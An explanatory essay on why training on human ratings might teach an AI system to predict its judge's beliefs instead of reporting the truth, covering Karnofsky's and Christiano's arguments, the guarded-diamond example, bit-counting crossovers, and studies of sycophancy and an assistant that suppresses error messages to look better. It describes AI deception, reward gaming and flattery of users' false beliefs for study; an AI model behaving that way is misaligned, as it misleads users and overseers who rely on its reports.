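# Why a learned system might model its judge instead of simply telling the truth

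## The two rules and the argument between them

Training by rating teaches an AI system tasks that nobody can specify exactly, such as answering open-ended questions well. The system gives an answer, a judge rates it, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to make well-rated kinds of answer more likely. The judge may be a person, a panel, or another model that imitates people's ratings. Developers hope this process will lead the system to answer honestly. Some AI safety researchers have argued that the system could instead learn to predict what the judge will believe and give that as its answer. A common objection is that predicting the judge is more complicated to learn, so training should settle on honesty.

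### How ratings produce a rule

These systems are neural networks, which are very large sets of adjustable numbers that together determine the output for a given input. After each batch of ratings, the training algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly in the direction that would have produced higher ratings, and it repeats this many times. The score of a way of answering is its total rating over all the training questions.

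People are too slow to rate every output, so developers usually collect a limited number of human judgments, often by asking someone which of two outputs is better. They then fit a second model to those judgments and use it to rate the rest. The second model learns the judge's regular mistakes along with the judge's good sense, so replacing the person with it does not obviously change the problem.

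Nobody writes down how the system should turn questions into answers. Its rule results from the adjustments made in training, and the ratings constrain that rule only loosely. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (Scott Alexander, 2022) gives an example in which a language model says that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. The trainer marks this answer wrong, and marks as right a reply that nothing happens and that anyone who disagrees is superstitious. The trainer does the same for stepping on a crack. These labels fit a rule of telling the truth, but they fit equally well a rule of giving the "superstitious" reply to every question, including one about sticking a fork in an electrical socket. Adding the socket question with a correct label rules that out, but other rules still fit, such as repeating the most popular answer from a question-and-answer website. When several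 rules fit the ratings equally well, which one the system learns depends on its inductive bias, its built-in tendency to arrive at some rules rather than others.

### Karnofsky's example

In *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* (2022), Holden Karnofsky gives an example based on his own earlier post, which argued that relations between the sexes before agriculture seem to have been bad. He supposes that the post was poorly reasoned and that better research would have found excellent gender equality in those societies. In the example, he asks a system in training whether pre-agricultural gender relations were bad. It answers that these societies were very equal and gives strong arguments and evidence. Karnofsky, defensive about his earlier conclusion, marks the answer as bad. The system tries again and says that gender relations were bad, and he marks that answer as good.

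So the ratings have penalised an accurate answer and rewarded one that matched the judge's error. Such cases may be rare, but the system learns a general rule from all its ratings, and Karnofsky sets out two candidates. The intended one, the honest rule, is to answer honestly, accurately and helpfully. The unintended one, the judge-modelling rule, is to understand the judge and give the answer the judge will think correct. The judge-modelling rule rates as well as the honest rule where the judge's beliefs are true, and better where they are false because it gives the false answer the judge expects, so training favours it in the long run.

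Karnofsky considers an obvious fix. Every hundred questions or so, he could bring in a panel to scrutinize an answer more closely, and mark the system down if it has been exploiting his personal mistakes. He doubts that this would work on a capable enough system, because the training would then reward answers that seem good to the panel, which presumably makes fewer mistakes than he does but still makes some.

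### The same argument in numbers

Suppose a system answers 100 questions and gets one point for each answer the judge marks correct. The system knows the true answer to every question, and the judge is wrong about five.

| Learned rule | Points where the judge is right (95 questions) | Points where the judge is wrong (5 questions) | Score | True answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest rule | 95 | 0 | 95 | 100 |
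| Judge-modelling rule that foresees two of the five errors | 95 | 2 | 97 | 98 |
| Judge-modelling rule that foresees all five errors | 95 | 5 | 100 | 95 |

The ranking of the rules by score is the exact reverse of their ranking by truth. All three give the same answer on 95 of the questions, so nobody could tell them apart from those questions alone. The other five are especially hard for the judge to pick out because they are, by construction, the ones on which the judge mistakes a false answer for a true one.

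The middle row matters because a system can gain without fully understanding its judge. Knowing one habit may be enough, such as a reluctance to mark down agreement with the judge's own published views. But the predictions have to be good. A rule that expected errors on four questions and was right about only two would give up two true answers that the judge would have accepted, and its score would return to 95.

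For the same reason, the errors have to be systematic, meaning predictable enough for a rule to anticipate. If the judge instead clicks the wrong button on five questions at random, the honest rule still averages 95, and no other rule can average more. The gap between the two rules' scores, five points or two in the table, comes entirely from the predictable errors.

### The objection and the two replies

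Karnofsky himself raises the simplicity objection, asking why a system would pick up "a complicated rule about manipulating humans" if "a simple rule about telling the truth performs almost as well". In the table, the truth-telling rule scores 95 points and the judge-modelling rule scores 100. Both rules require the system to know a good deal about the world, but the judge-modelling rule seems to also require a theory of the judge, including the judge's blind spots and vanity. A learner that favours simplicity even slightly might never learn it.

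Many specialists have held a similar view. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2021) drew on about seven years of conversations with machine learning researchers. His impression was that a large share of the optimists among them expected to find a way to get smart enough models to report their beliefs honestly, without gaming the measure used to train them.

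In one of his replies, Karnofsky denies that honesty is simple. Many questions are open-ended and mixed up with values and judgment calls. For example, it is unclear what would count as a "truthful" answer to whether ancient gender relations were *bad*. He suggests that people are really hoping for a system that behaves as they would want if they understood every consideration available to it. That could easily be harder to specify than behaving in whatever way people actually reward.

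In his other reply, he grants that modeling the judge is more complex, but says a capable enough system will probably learn to do it anyway because it performs better. He supports this by analogy with people, who tend to work out how their supervisors judge them.

The two replies are independent. If honesty is the more complex rule, the objection fails, since the judge-modelling rule would be simpler and also score higher. If honesty is simpler, the answer to the objection depends entirely on the claim about performance. Karnofsky gives each reply a short paragraph and hedges both, and he cites no experiment in which a learner faced this choice.

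### What has to be true

Spelled out, the argument that training will favour the judge-modelling rule over a simpler honest one needs four premises:

1. The judge errs predictably.
2. The gain in score from anticipating those errors outweighs any extra complexity in the rule.
3. Training actually finds the better-scoring rule.
4. The learner is capable enough to model the judge and act on the model.

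The premise about predictable error is the easiest to grant. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, an essay in *Distill*, points out that people have limited knowledge and reasoning ability and various cognitive and ethical biases, and that these biases interact with how a question is asked. Ajeya Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures*, imagines the Catholic Church training an AI in the 1400s. A system that discovered that the Earth goes round the Sun would probably get more reward by hiding or softening the fact than by stating it. She would be very surprised if today's raters had no comparable blind spots.

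Even if the judge never erred in training, the honest rule would have no advantage, because both rules would score equally well. The system's inductive bias would then determine which one it learned.

Whether the gain justifies the complexity depends partly on the amount of data. Christiano (2021) says in *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly* that if developers collect ratings forever, sometimes err, and do nothing clever about the errors, training ends up at the judge-modelling rule however strongly the learner leaned towards honesty at the start. Real training stops at some point, so a simpler honest rule could win if the errors are few enough.

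Karnofsky does not argue for the remaining two premises. He says he is assuming that the system will learn whatever rule performs best, even a complicated one that requires human-like reasoning about psychology. He limits the claim to extremely advanced systems and also assumes that developers take no specific countermeasures. His conclusion is therefore conditional, and it does not cover weaker systems or training processes that tend to stop at a good rule before reaching the best one.

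A formal version of the argument shows the same dependence. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that if the judge makes learnable mistakes during training, every "robustly capable" agent is dishonest and gives the answers its judge would believe. They define a robustly capable agent as one that chooses the highest-scoring policy under every change in its environment. This definition assumes the premises about training and capability and gives no weight to simplicity. The theorem therefore confirms that the conclusion follows for an ideal learner, but it doesn't show how close any real network comes to being one.

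Their companion theorem covers a judge who makes no mistakes in training but would make some in situations outside it. If the training method is indifferent between equally capable agents, it may then produce the one that models the judge. This result establishes only a risk, whereas the first theorem makes a universal claim.

### Where the idea came from

Versions of the worry are older than Karnofsky's essay. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had argued that the best possible predictor of a set of human labels will always model the human who supplies them. Christiano gave the contrast much of its present form in 2021. His "intended" model answers by translating its world model, its internal picture of how things are and what will happen, into ordinary language. His "instrumental" model uses the same picture to predict what the people producing the training data would say. He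 argued that training might produce the instrumental model because it might be simpler and because it fits the data even where people make mistakes.

In December of that year the Alignment Research Center published a longer treatment, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). It describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault while its owners watch through a camera. Someone steals the diamond and tampers with the camera so that the picture still shows it in place. A "direct translator" would report what the AI's world model contains, namely that the diamond is gone. A "human simulator" would work out what a person watching the video would conclude, and report that the diamond is safe.

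Christiano and colleagues accept that any systematic error in the data favours the human simulator, but they discuss this only in an appendix. They saw many promising ways to remove or tolerate bad labels, and thought the tie that remains when the labels are perfect was more likely to be a fundamental obstacle. They also reasoned that a training method with a real bias towards honesty would still learn honesty from slightly flawed data. Karnofsky's argument depends on the judge's mistakes, which three of the argument's main developers considered a comparatively tractable problem.

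Cotra extended the idea from question-answering to a system that does many kinds of work under human feedback, and called the resulting strategy "playing the training game". Karnofsky names her essay as his most direct inspiration. He claims no originality and aimed to put the same ideas in plain language.

### Modelling a judge without wanting to deceive

Cotra and Karnofsky both ask whether advanced AI might try to seize power, and they freely discuss deception and manipulation. The choice between the two rules can be discussed without these topics, because a judge-modelling rule is a procedure for selecting answers, and a network could follow it without aiming to mislead anyone.

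Training can produce misleading behaviour even when the system has no model of its judge. Karnofsky cites a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping. Ratings from a single camera angle were enough to produce this behaviour. The example is good evidence that training rewards appearances, but much weaker evidence that a system will learn how its judge thinks.

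The minimal claim is that a system's answers follow the judge's beliefs where those beliefs are wrong. An experimenter who knows where the judge is wrong can check this from the answers alone. Stronger claims involve motives. Reward-seeking means choosing a behaviour because of a belief about what the grader rewards. "Deceptive alignment" usually means something stronger still, that a system has its own aims and behaves well in training to gain influence later. Christiano calls his instrumental policy closely related to deceptive alignment, but he thinks the idea of an instrumental policy makes sense without it. He often has in mind models that game the training measure for its own sake.

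## How large a gain in score pays for a more complex rule

Whether the simplicity objection succeeds depends on how much longer the judge-modelling rule is than the truth-telling one, how many of the judge's errors it predicts, and how many rated examples the system trains on. We can combine these quantities using information theory, because it measures both complexity and error in bits.

### Counting complexity and error in bits

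The description length of a rule is the number of bits it takes to write the rule down in some fixed language, such as a programming language. If the rule predicts the judge's ratings imperfectly, its misfit is the number of additional bits it takes to list the exceptions. The rule and the list of exceptions together are enough to reconstruct every rating the judge gave.

A learner with a preference for simplicity chooses the rule with the smallest total:

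total cost = description length + N × (misfit per example)

Here N is the number of rated examples. The description length is counted once, whatever N is, while the misfit grows with every example.

Suppose the questions have yes-or-no answers, so that each rating reveals which answer the judge believes. The honest rule predicts the true answer and fails wherever the judge is wrong. If the judge is wrong about a fraction e of the questions, and nothing in the rule indicates which ones, the list of exceptions costs

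H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

bits per question. For a judge who errs on 5% of questions this comes to 0.286 bits. A rule that predicts the judge perfectly needs no list, so it saves 0.286 bits on every question.

Write K for a rule's description length and m for its misfit per example. The judge-modelling rule has the lower total when

K(judge-modelling) + N × m(judge-modelling) < K(honest) + N × m(honest).

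Solving for N gives the crossover, the number of examples at which the two totals are equal:

N* = (extra bits in the judge-modelling rule) ÷ (bits saved per example)

With fewer examples than N*, the learner settles on honesty. With more, it settles on modelling the judge.

In the earlier example of 100 questions, predicting all five of the judge's errors saves only about 29 bits. So with 100 questions, the objection holds against any judge-modelling rule that needs more than about 29 extra bits, even though that rule scores better.

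### Worked numbers

The table assumes that the judge-modelling rule is 10,000 bits longer than the honest rule. That figure is purely an illustration.

| Judge's error rate | Errors the rule predicts | Bits saved per example | Crossover N* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | all | 0.286 | about 35,000 |
| 5% | half | 0.118 | about 85,000 |
| 5% | none | 0 | never |
| 1% | all | 0.081 | about 124,000 |
| 0.1% | all | 0.011 | about 877,000 |

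Predicting half the errors saves less than half the bits, because the remaining errors are rarer and a rare error takes more bits to identify than a common one. For the same reason, cutting the error rate of the ratings fifty-fold, from 5% to 0.1%, multiplies the crossover by only 25.

A company can collect this many examples. It can pay people for tens of thousands of ratings, and a model that imitates those people can rate as many answers as the company has computing power for. But if the extra length were a billion bits, every crossover in the table would be 100,000 times larger.

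The system can also learn about the judge in parts. Suppose a 100-bit addition to the honest rule, such as "agree with whatever the judge has published", predicts a fifth of the judge's errors. It saves about 0.044 bits per example, so after roughly 2,300 examples it has saved as many bits as it added. A full judge model must then improve on the honest rule plus this addition, which moves its crossover from 35,000 examples to about 41,000. A learner of this kind would pick up simple habits of pleasing the judge long before it modelled the judge in general.

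### Random and systematic errors

In the row with no predictable errors, the judge makes mistakes only at random. Both rules then need the same list of exceptions, which takes 0.286 bits per question. The judge-modelling rule is still 10,000 bits longer, and the extra length does not shorten the list, so the honest rule always has the shorter total. Random mistakes on one question in twenty therefore never favour the judge-modelling rule, but a single predictable mistake per thousand questions eventually does.

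Pooling several raters removes random errors much better than systematic ones. If three people each err independently on 5% of questions, their majority verdict is wrong on about 0.7%. If all three hold the same misconception, the majority is wrong as often as each of them is. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) applies this point to distressed raters. It finds that a systematic bias from a distressed minority can survive pooling and influence the trained system, even when the dataset is large, and it examines the role of shared working conditions. Because the analysis uses stated modelling assumptions and illustrative values, it shows that such a bias can survive but does not estimate its size.

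Which errors count as random also depends on the learner. Christiano gives the example of a person who counts the chairs in a room and misses one hidden behind something else. The wrong count favours the judge-modelling rule only if the system knows about the chair and can tell that the person will miss it. A more capable system can therefore predict errors that were noise to a weaker one, which lowers the crossover even if the judge does not change.

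Modeling the judge can raise a system's score even where the judge makes no mistake of fact. Christiano and colleagues note that if training rewards exact imitation of human answers, anything arbitrary in those answers has the same effect as an error. An honest system might phrase a correct answer differently from the person or give a different probability, while a system that predicts the person matches these details too.

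### Unlimited data and flawless data

Christiano claims that endless ratings with uncorrected mistakes lead to the judge-modelling rule, whatever the learner's initial bias. This follows from the formula, because a finite number of extra bits divided by any saving above zero gives a finite crossover, which unlimited data will pass.

The claim assumes that predictable mistakes keep coming. If developers corrected them fast enough, the total gain in score could level off below the penalty for the added complexity, and the crossover would never happen. The claim also assumes that the network can represent the judge-modelling rule, and that its preference for honesty acts as a penalty that does not grow with the data. Finally, it assumes that the learner responds to all the evidence, which some researchers doubt that training achieves. The claim also doesn't specify how much data the crossover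 requires, and a crossover that took a trillion examples would be of little practical interest.

When the judge makes no mistakes, the saving is zero, so the inductive bias alone decides and the learner chooses the shorter rule at any value of N. In Christiano's illustrative figures, the judge-modelling rule is shorter, so the learner would choose it even if the judge never erred.

A bias towards honesty can withstand some rate of mistakes between these two extremes, which Christiano and colleagues call a "margin of error". They reason that if the learner needs only 10,000 examples, it can clearly tolerate an error rate well below 1 in 10,000, because the data would then probably contain no errors. Counting bits suggests a wider margin whenever the honest rule is substantially simpler. Pointing out one error among 10,000 examples takes about 13 bits, so the learner could still prefer an honest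 rule that was 300 bits shorter despite about 23 predictable errors.

### Judges who see only part of what happened

A judge who reasons well can still make predictable errors when they cannot see some of the evidence. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) work out the consequences for training on human ratings, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

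In this model, the system sees everything in its environment, but the judge sees only certain observations, such as a log file, and forms a belief about what happened from them. When comparing two runs of the system, the judge tends to prefer the one with the higher expected value under that belief, and does so more reliably when the difference is larger. If the training algorithm treats the judge as having seen everything, comparisons are unlimited, and the environment's state fully determines the observations, then training selects the system whose behaviour looks best to the judge.

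Lang and colleagues compare this system with one that maximises true value. They define two failures:

- *Deceptive inflation*: the judge overestimates the system's performance by more, on average, than under the truly best behaviour, and the system looks better as a result.
- *Overjustification*: the judge underestimates the system's performance by less than under the truly best behaviour, but the true value is lower. The system has spent something the judge cares about on making a good impression.

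Scott Emmons, who co-wrote the paper, gave an example of each in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, a podcast episode hosted by Daniel Filan. Both examples come from being told to clean the house as a child. Sweeping the dirt under the couch is deceptive inflation. Taking a needless detour through the living room with the broom, past parents who are trying to watch television, is overjustification.

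According to the paper's main theorem, a system that is optimal in appearance but not in truth must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, when compared with one that is truly optimal but does not appear so.

In one of the paper's examples, an assistant installs software. Installing graphics drivers always works and is worth 1 point. The assistant can then try to install CUDA, a package that needs those drivers. In one version, the attempt succeeds half the time, and success adds 10 points while failure subtracts 5. The assistant can also suppress error messages by adding an instruction to the command. The user dislikes this, so a hidden failure subtracts 6 points instead of 5.

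After a hidden failure, the log shows only the drivers, just as it would if the assistant had stopped once they were in place. If the user considers these explanations equally likely, they value this log at −2, because stopping is worth 1 point in total and a hidden failure −5. The user values a visible failure correctly, at −4. Hiding the error therefore makes the outcome one point worse but raises the user's estimate of it by two points.

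| What the assistant does after the drivers | True average value | Average value as the user sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA and shows any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 |

Training on this user's preferences selects the assistant that hides errors. But if the user thinks the probability of a hidden failure is above 5/6, a log that never mentions CUDA looks worse than an error message, and training selects the assistant that shows its errors. Lang and colleagues tested this by training on the choices of a simulated user, and the switch happened where the theory predicted.

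A more suspicious user is not always better off. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, and the user is 90% sure that a silent log conceals a failure. The best course is now to stop after installing the drivers, which is worth 1 point, but this user would estimate its value at −4.4. The user would correctly value an open attempt at CUDA at −2.5, so training selects that instead. The assistant then attempts an installation that will probably fail, to show that it is hiding nothing. This is overjustification, and it leaves the user correctly informed but 3.5 points worse off.

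These results support the premise that a judge's limits create a score gap, but they are weaker evidence that the system models the judge. Emmons told Filan that the definitions deliberately leave out the system's internal reasoning, and that a system can arrive at deceptive inflation by trial and error. In the software example, the winning behaviour takes one short addition to a command. This adds very little description length, so the calculation in bits would predict an early crossover, but the learned rule might only be "suppress error messages".

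### When more ratings cannot help

Lang and colleagues show that knowing exactly what the user believes sometimes lets developers correct for the user's limited view, but not always. In the software example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant has suppressed error messages, so the user's choices reveal only an average of how much the user values the two kinds of success. Some possible values for each kind fit every choice the user could make and still favour hiding errors. In the paper's test, an algorithm that took the user's beliefs into account continued to hide errors.

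In a follow-up, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Lang and a co-author call a model of the judge's beliefs "complete" if, roughly, any change in the judge's values that leaves all the feedback the same also leaves the true value of every outcome the same. With a complete model, developers can recover the true values from feedback. With an incomplete one, some ambiguity remains however much feedback they collect.

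The working paper *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) considers two possible worlds that differ only on a small fraction of questions, where the feedback is biased. It gives a lower bound on the value a learner must expect to lose by confusing the two worlds. The bound shrinks exponentially as the number of queries grows, which suggests that enough ratings solve the problem, but only if the two worlds produce different ratings. If the bias makes the ratings identical, as in the software example, the learner cannot tell the worlds apart however many queries it makes.

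### From a biased preference to a changed system

The calculation in bits treats training as a choice between two complete rules. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses something closer to the procedure developers use. It defines sycophancy as endorsing a false belief that the user has signalled, and traces it from the raters' preferences to the behaviour of the trained system.

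In the procedure's first stage, developers fit a reward model to the raters' comparisons. Some of these comparisons pair an answer that agrees with the user's false belief with one that corrects it. For each such pair, the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer is the logarithm of the probability that they prefer it divided by the probability that they don't. The average of these log-odds over all such pairs measures the raters' bias. A reward model that can fit the preferences exactly gives agreeing answers a higher average reward than correcting ones if and only if this average is positive.

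A reward model can score correction higher on average even if raters prefer agreement most of the time. Suppose raters favour the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the false belief is outrageous. The log-odds of preferring agreement are about +0.41 for each of the nine and −4.6 for the tenth, so the average is slightly negative and correction scores higher.

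Developers next train the system to earn a high reward without moving too far from its starting behaviour. In the ideal case, the final probability of each answer is proportional to

(starting probability) × e^(β × reward)

where β is the strength of the optimisation. As an illustration, let a model agree with a false belief 20% of the time at the start, and let every agreeing answer earn one unit more reward than every correcting one. Training raises agreement to about 40% at β = 1 and about 65% at β = 2. A model that starts at 1% reaches only about 3% at β = 1. Training on biased ratings therefore has much less effect on a model that already corrects the user with confidence.

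The formula does not include the number of examples, which limits Christiano's claim. When developers hold β fixed, the pull towards the starting behaviour applies to every question, and adding questions does not weaken it. Training with this penalty ends at a compromise between the starting behaviour and the behaviour with the highest reward, and raising β moves the compromise towards the latter. With strong optimisation, the average reward also becomes an unreliable guide, because a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards can reverse the direction of the change.

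Shapira and colleagues also measured how common the bias is. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. Publicly available reward models gave agreeing replies the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Generating more replies and keeping the one with the highest reward made sycophancy more frequent on those prompts and less frequent on the rest. So training on ratings can make a system more or less honest, depending on the question. Because every prompt in the test put pressure on the model to agree, the 30–40% can't be used as an error rate in the crossover formula.

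The theory assumes unlimited comparison data and perfect optimisation. It also does not require the system to model anyone. A habit of agreeing with the user is enough, and raters will reward that habit whether they share the user's misconception or find agreement supportive.

### Whether real networks make this trade

Training adjusts a neural network's parameters a little at a time, without computing description lengths or adding up misfits. The calculation is useful only if this process happens to produce a similar trade-off between complexity and fit. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) found that it does in small transformers, the type of network behind language models.

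One task was to predict the next ball drawn from an urn after seeing earlier draws. All the urns came from a fixed training set. A network could estimate the mix of balls from the draws, which works for any urn, or it could memorise the training urns and work out which one it was seeing. Memorising predicts the training data better but takes a longer description, especially when there are many urns. At intermediate numbers of urns, the networks began by estimating and switched to memorising as training continued.

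Wurgaft and colleagues describe the change with a formula much like the one above. Their crossover is

N* = (C ÷ (γ × ΔL))^(1/(1 − α))

where N counts training steps, C is the extra complexity penalty of memorising, ΔL is its advantage in average prediction error, and γ and α are constants that depend on the task and the network. They fitted only three constants in all, and the resulting model matched the networks' predictions closely. On a linear-regression task, for instance, it accounted for 97% of the variation on average.

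The formula differs from simple bit-counting because of its exponent. Evidence builds up more slowly than the number of training steps, so a small advantage takes disproportionately long to have an effect. Suppose evidence grows with the square root of N. If only half of a judge's errors are predictable, the crossover then comes about 5.9 times later than if all of them are, compared with 2.4 times later under simple bit-counting. As the advantage in fit approaches zero, the crossover is delayed without limit, so the simpler strategy can persist however long training goes on. This favours honesty when the judge's predictable errors are very rare. However, wider networks had a smaller complexity penalty and turned to memorising more readily, so a lead in simplicity may protect honesty less in larger systems.

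Memorising urns is very different from understanding a person's blind spots. The tasks also had only two serious candidate strategies, and the researchers could write both as programs. They estimated each strategy's complexity by compressing its code and data. Nobody can do that for "answer honestly" or "predict what this judge will believe" inside a large language model, because nobody knows how to write either rule as a program that uses the model's own internal representation of the world. The 10,000 bits in the table are therefore a placeholder for a difference in complexity that nobody has measured. The difference could even be negative, since the judge-modelling rule may be the shorter of the two.

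## Whether truth-telling is the simpler rule

The idea that honesty is the simpler rule draws on everyday experience of lying. A liar has to remember both what is true and what they have said to whom, and keep the two apart, which most people find tiring. Telling the truth requires only remembering what is true. A system that models its judge seems to be in the liar's position, since it has to represent both the world and what the judge believes about it.

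A person's beliefs already come in roughly the form in which the person reports them, while a neural network's internal state is a long list of numbers that must be translated into sentences. Unlike a human liar, a system that models its judge also has no lies to remember, because it can work out afresh for each question what the judge would conclude. Truth-telling is the simpler rule only if the rule for translating the system's internal state is shorter than a rule for finding the judge's belief, and that depends heavily on what the system has already learned for other reasons.

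### Questions without a plain answer

Karnofsky's example in *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* supports his reply that honesty may not be simple. To say truthfully whether pre-agricultural gender relations were bad, a system has to decide what counts as "bad", which might include violence, control over food, or the freedom to leave a marriage. It also has to decide whether to compare those societies with later ones or with an ideal. The archaeological facts don't answer these questions, so a rule of telling the truth needs a way to choose between interpretations. The rule "give the answer the judge rewards" doesn't need one, because the judge's reaction already reflects whatever standard the judge applies.

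An honest system could avoid some of this work by describing the evidence and saying that the verdict depends on the standard. But it would still have to recognise which questions need that kind of answer.

The reply is much weaker for plain matters of fact. Friedl and colleagues define an honest answer in one line, as the value the agent considers most probable. (They call an answer truthful only if it is correct, so an honest agent can be wrong.) The definition is short partly because it assumes that every question names a variable in the agent's model of the world. They ask what honesty would mean if nothing in the model corresponded to the question, but leave this for future work. So even a factual question may need to be translated into the terms of the agent's model, and Christiano's argument is about the length of that translation.

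### Pointing at what the labeller will say

A system that predicts events involving people must already model how people talk and behave, including the people who label its training data. To find the labeller's answer, it needs to look up only one more fact in that model, which is what ends up in the training set. But to answer honestly, it has to specify how words like "theft" and "blackmail" correspond to its own internal quantities, and natural language contains much detail that no short formula captures.

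Christiano illustrated this in 2021 with some figures:

| Part of the system | Honest rule | Judge-modelling rule |
|---|---|---|
| World model | 1 trillion bits | 1 trillion bits |
| Getting answers out of the world model | 10,000 bits | 1,000 bits |

Christiano chose these numbers as an illustration and did not measure them. They make the judge-modelling rule 9,000 bits shorter, whereas the placeholder in the earlier crossover table made it 10,000 bits longer. The trillion bits cancel out because both rules are assumed to use the same world model, and the result depends mostly on this assumption. Knowledge of human psychology takes many bits to specify, but the system already has it. A network trained only to forecast the weather would have to learn it separately, so the intuition about lying would be closer to the truth for that network. Language models learn from vast amounts of human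 writing, so they are nearer to Christiano's case.

The same sharing might help honesty, though. A follow-up post based on work with Christiano, *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, compares two conditional lengths:

K(honest | world model) and K(judge-modelling | world model)

Each rule's complexity is the number of bits it needs once the world model is available. A world model that includes people should contain a lot of information about language, since it has to predict what they say. An honest rule might reuse that information, which would remove its disadvantage. The post treats this as very plausible but describes two ways it could fail. If the system represents people as collections of neurons, the meanings of words may be hard to extract. If it represents them at a higher level, including their biases, the simplest way to borrow their use of language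 may copy the biases too, and the supposedly honest rule would repeat the judge's mistakes.

Christiano proposed a training method intended to offset the extra bits needed to specify honesty. The learner first specifies both ways of producing answers, telling the truth and modelling the judge, along with the half of the world model that leaves out how people answer questions. By his figures, this takes half a trillion bits plus 11,000. The learner then fills in the other half, accepting only versions in which the two ways agree on a set of reliable examples. If correct language use takes 10,000 bits to specify, only about one in 2^10,000 candidate models of people would produce that agreement by chance. The requirement therefore saves 10,000 bits on the second half, bringing the total to a trillion bits plus 1,000, the same as for modelling the judge.

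Even if everything worked, honesty would only become as simple as modelling the judge. The follow-up post also found that a judge-modelling system could get the same reduction in complexity by imposing a different requirement, for example that one part of each training example must predict another. That requirement might already determine most of how people use language, in which case honesty would reduce the complexity little further. Christiano later wrote that he didn't think his method had succeeded, although he was reasonably optimistic that some approach would.

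### The guarded diamond

The diamond example in *Eliciting latent knowledge* was built to make this choice concrete, and its details matter for the question of simplicity. Christiano and colleagues set it up as follows:

1. A *predictor* receives the first part of a video of the vault and a proposed sequence of actions by the security system. It predicts the rest of the video.
2. A search procedure tries many sequences and picks one whose predicted video looks good to people.
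3. The owners worry that a good-looking video could hide a theft, so they add a *reporter*. This is a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"
4. They train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to be confident of the right answer.

Christiano and colleagues make precise what the reporter might learn by supposing that the predictor and the person each reason with a Bayes net, a set of variables connected by probabilities. The person's net has a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The predictor's net might instead have a variable for what occupies each point in space.

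| | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| What it reads from the predictor | Conclusions about what is happening in the vault | The video and the actions |
| What it does next | Converts those conclusions into the person's variables | Runs the person's own reasoning on the video |
| What it needs to contain | A dictionary between the two nets | A model of how the person reasons |
| Answer in the training cases | Correct | Correct |
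| Answer after an undetectable theft | "The diamond is gone" | "The diamond is safe" |

The dictionary is easy to write for the diamond's location. It goes through the points in space, finds the diamond, and checks which of the person's categories that point falls under. The predictor must also contain information about the theft to translate, because it could not have predicted what a hacked camera would show without representing the hacking in some way.

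In related notes, Christiano wrote the two rules as functions of the observations:

- honest answer = Answer(question, c(what the system infers from the observations))
- judge-modelling answer = Answer(question, what the person would infer from the observations)

Here c is the correspondence between the system's model and the person's. The honest rule has to specify c, while the judge-modelling rule has to specify the person's model of the world. This version of the argument doesn't assume that the system already predicts people for some other purpose. Christiano suspected that the person's model would still be simpler to specify than c. People may have arrived at their model through something like a search for simple models that predict well, which would make it easy for a learner that favours simplicity to find. He saw no similar reason for c to be simple, but he was not very confident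 in this argument.

### Penalising complexity

Because both reporters give perfect answers in training, Christiano and colleagues looked for a penalty that would favor the direct translator. The obvious candidate was a penalty on complexity, and their case for it is essentially the simplicity objection. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of a person, including how all the person's concepts relate to each other, whereas the translator only needs to specify how the predictor represents each concept. Training a separate reporter for a single question should increase the difference in complexity, since the translator would then need to cover only a few concepts, while the simulator would still need most of the model of the person.

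Their counterexample is a very large predictor. A model of the person stays the same size however capable the predictor becomes, but the dictionary may grow. For example, the dictionary might have to translate a physical description of a room into the number of people in it. This translation is fairly short if the predictor represents rigid bodies, but it has to cross more and more layers of abstraction if the predictor represents molecules, atoms or fields. If a model of the person takes a million bits, a dictionary of 100,000 bits would be much simpler, but one of 2 million bits would be more complex.

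Christiano and colleagues concede that the physics example is unrealistic and could not continue forever, because the physical world has finite complexity. They worry more about networks whose internal concepts do not correspond neatly to human ones, and they think translation was plausibly already quite complex for the deep learning models of 2021.

### Penalising computation time

Penalizing computation seems more likely to favor honesty. The simulator must run a person's reasoning from scratch to answer even one question, while the translator can look up results the predictor has already computed.

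The predictor's size is also a problem. If it has 10^13 variables, answering a question may mean reading a great many of them, which takes a lot of computation even if each reading takes little. A simulator whose running time stayed constant as the predictor grew would eventually be faster.

But the simulator's running time might not stay constant. Exact inference in a person's model of the world is intractable, since the world contains problems such as recovering a message from its encrypted form. A simulator can only do the best inference it can with the computation available, whereas the translator can reuse the predictor's work. The counterexample therefore works only if the training questions never require inference hard enough to give the translator an advantage. Christiano and colleagues said this counterexample left much more hope than their earlier ones, and they could not rule out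 that a cleverly designed dataset would make honesty the faster rule.

Another approach was to penalise the reporter for waiting until late in the predictor's computation. The simulator needs the predicted video, which comes last, while the translator could stop as soon as the predictor had established that a robber took the diamond. This fails when the judge's belief becomes predictable before the truth does. Suppose a careful robber hacks the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. When the camera is hacked, it is still uncertain whether a theft will happen, but already certain that the owners will believe the diamond is safe. A reporter penalised for answering late could therefore learn to say "safe" at that point.

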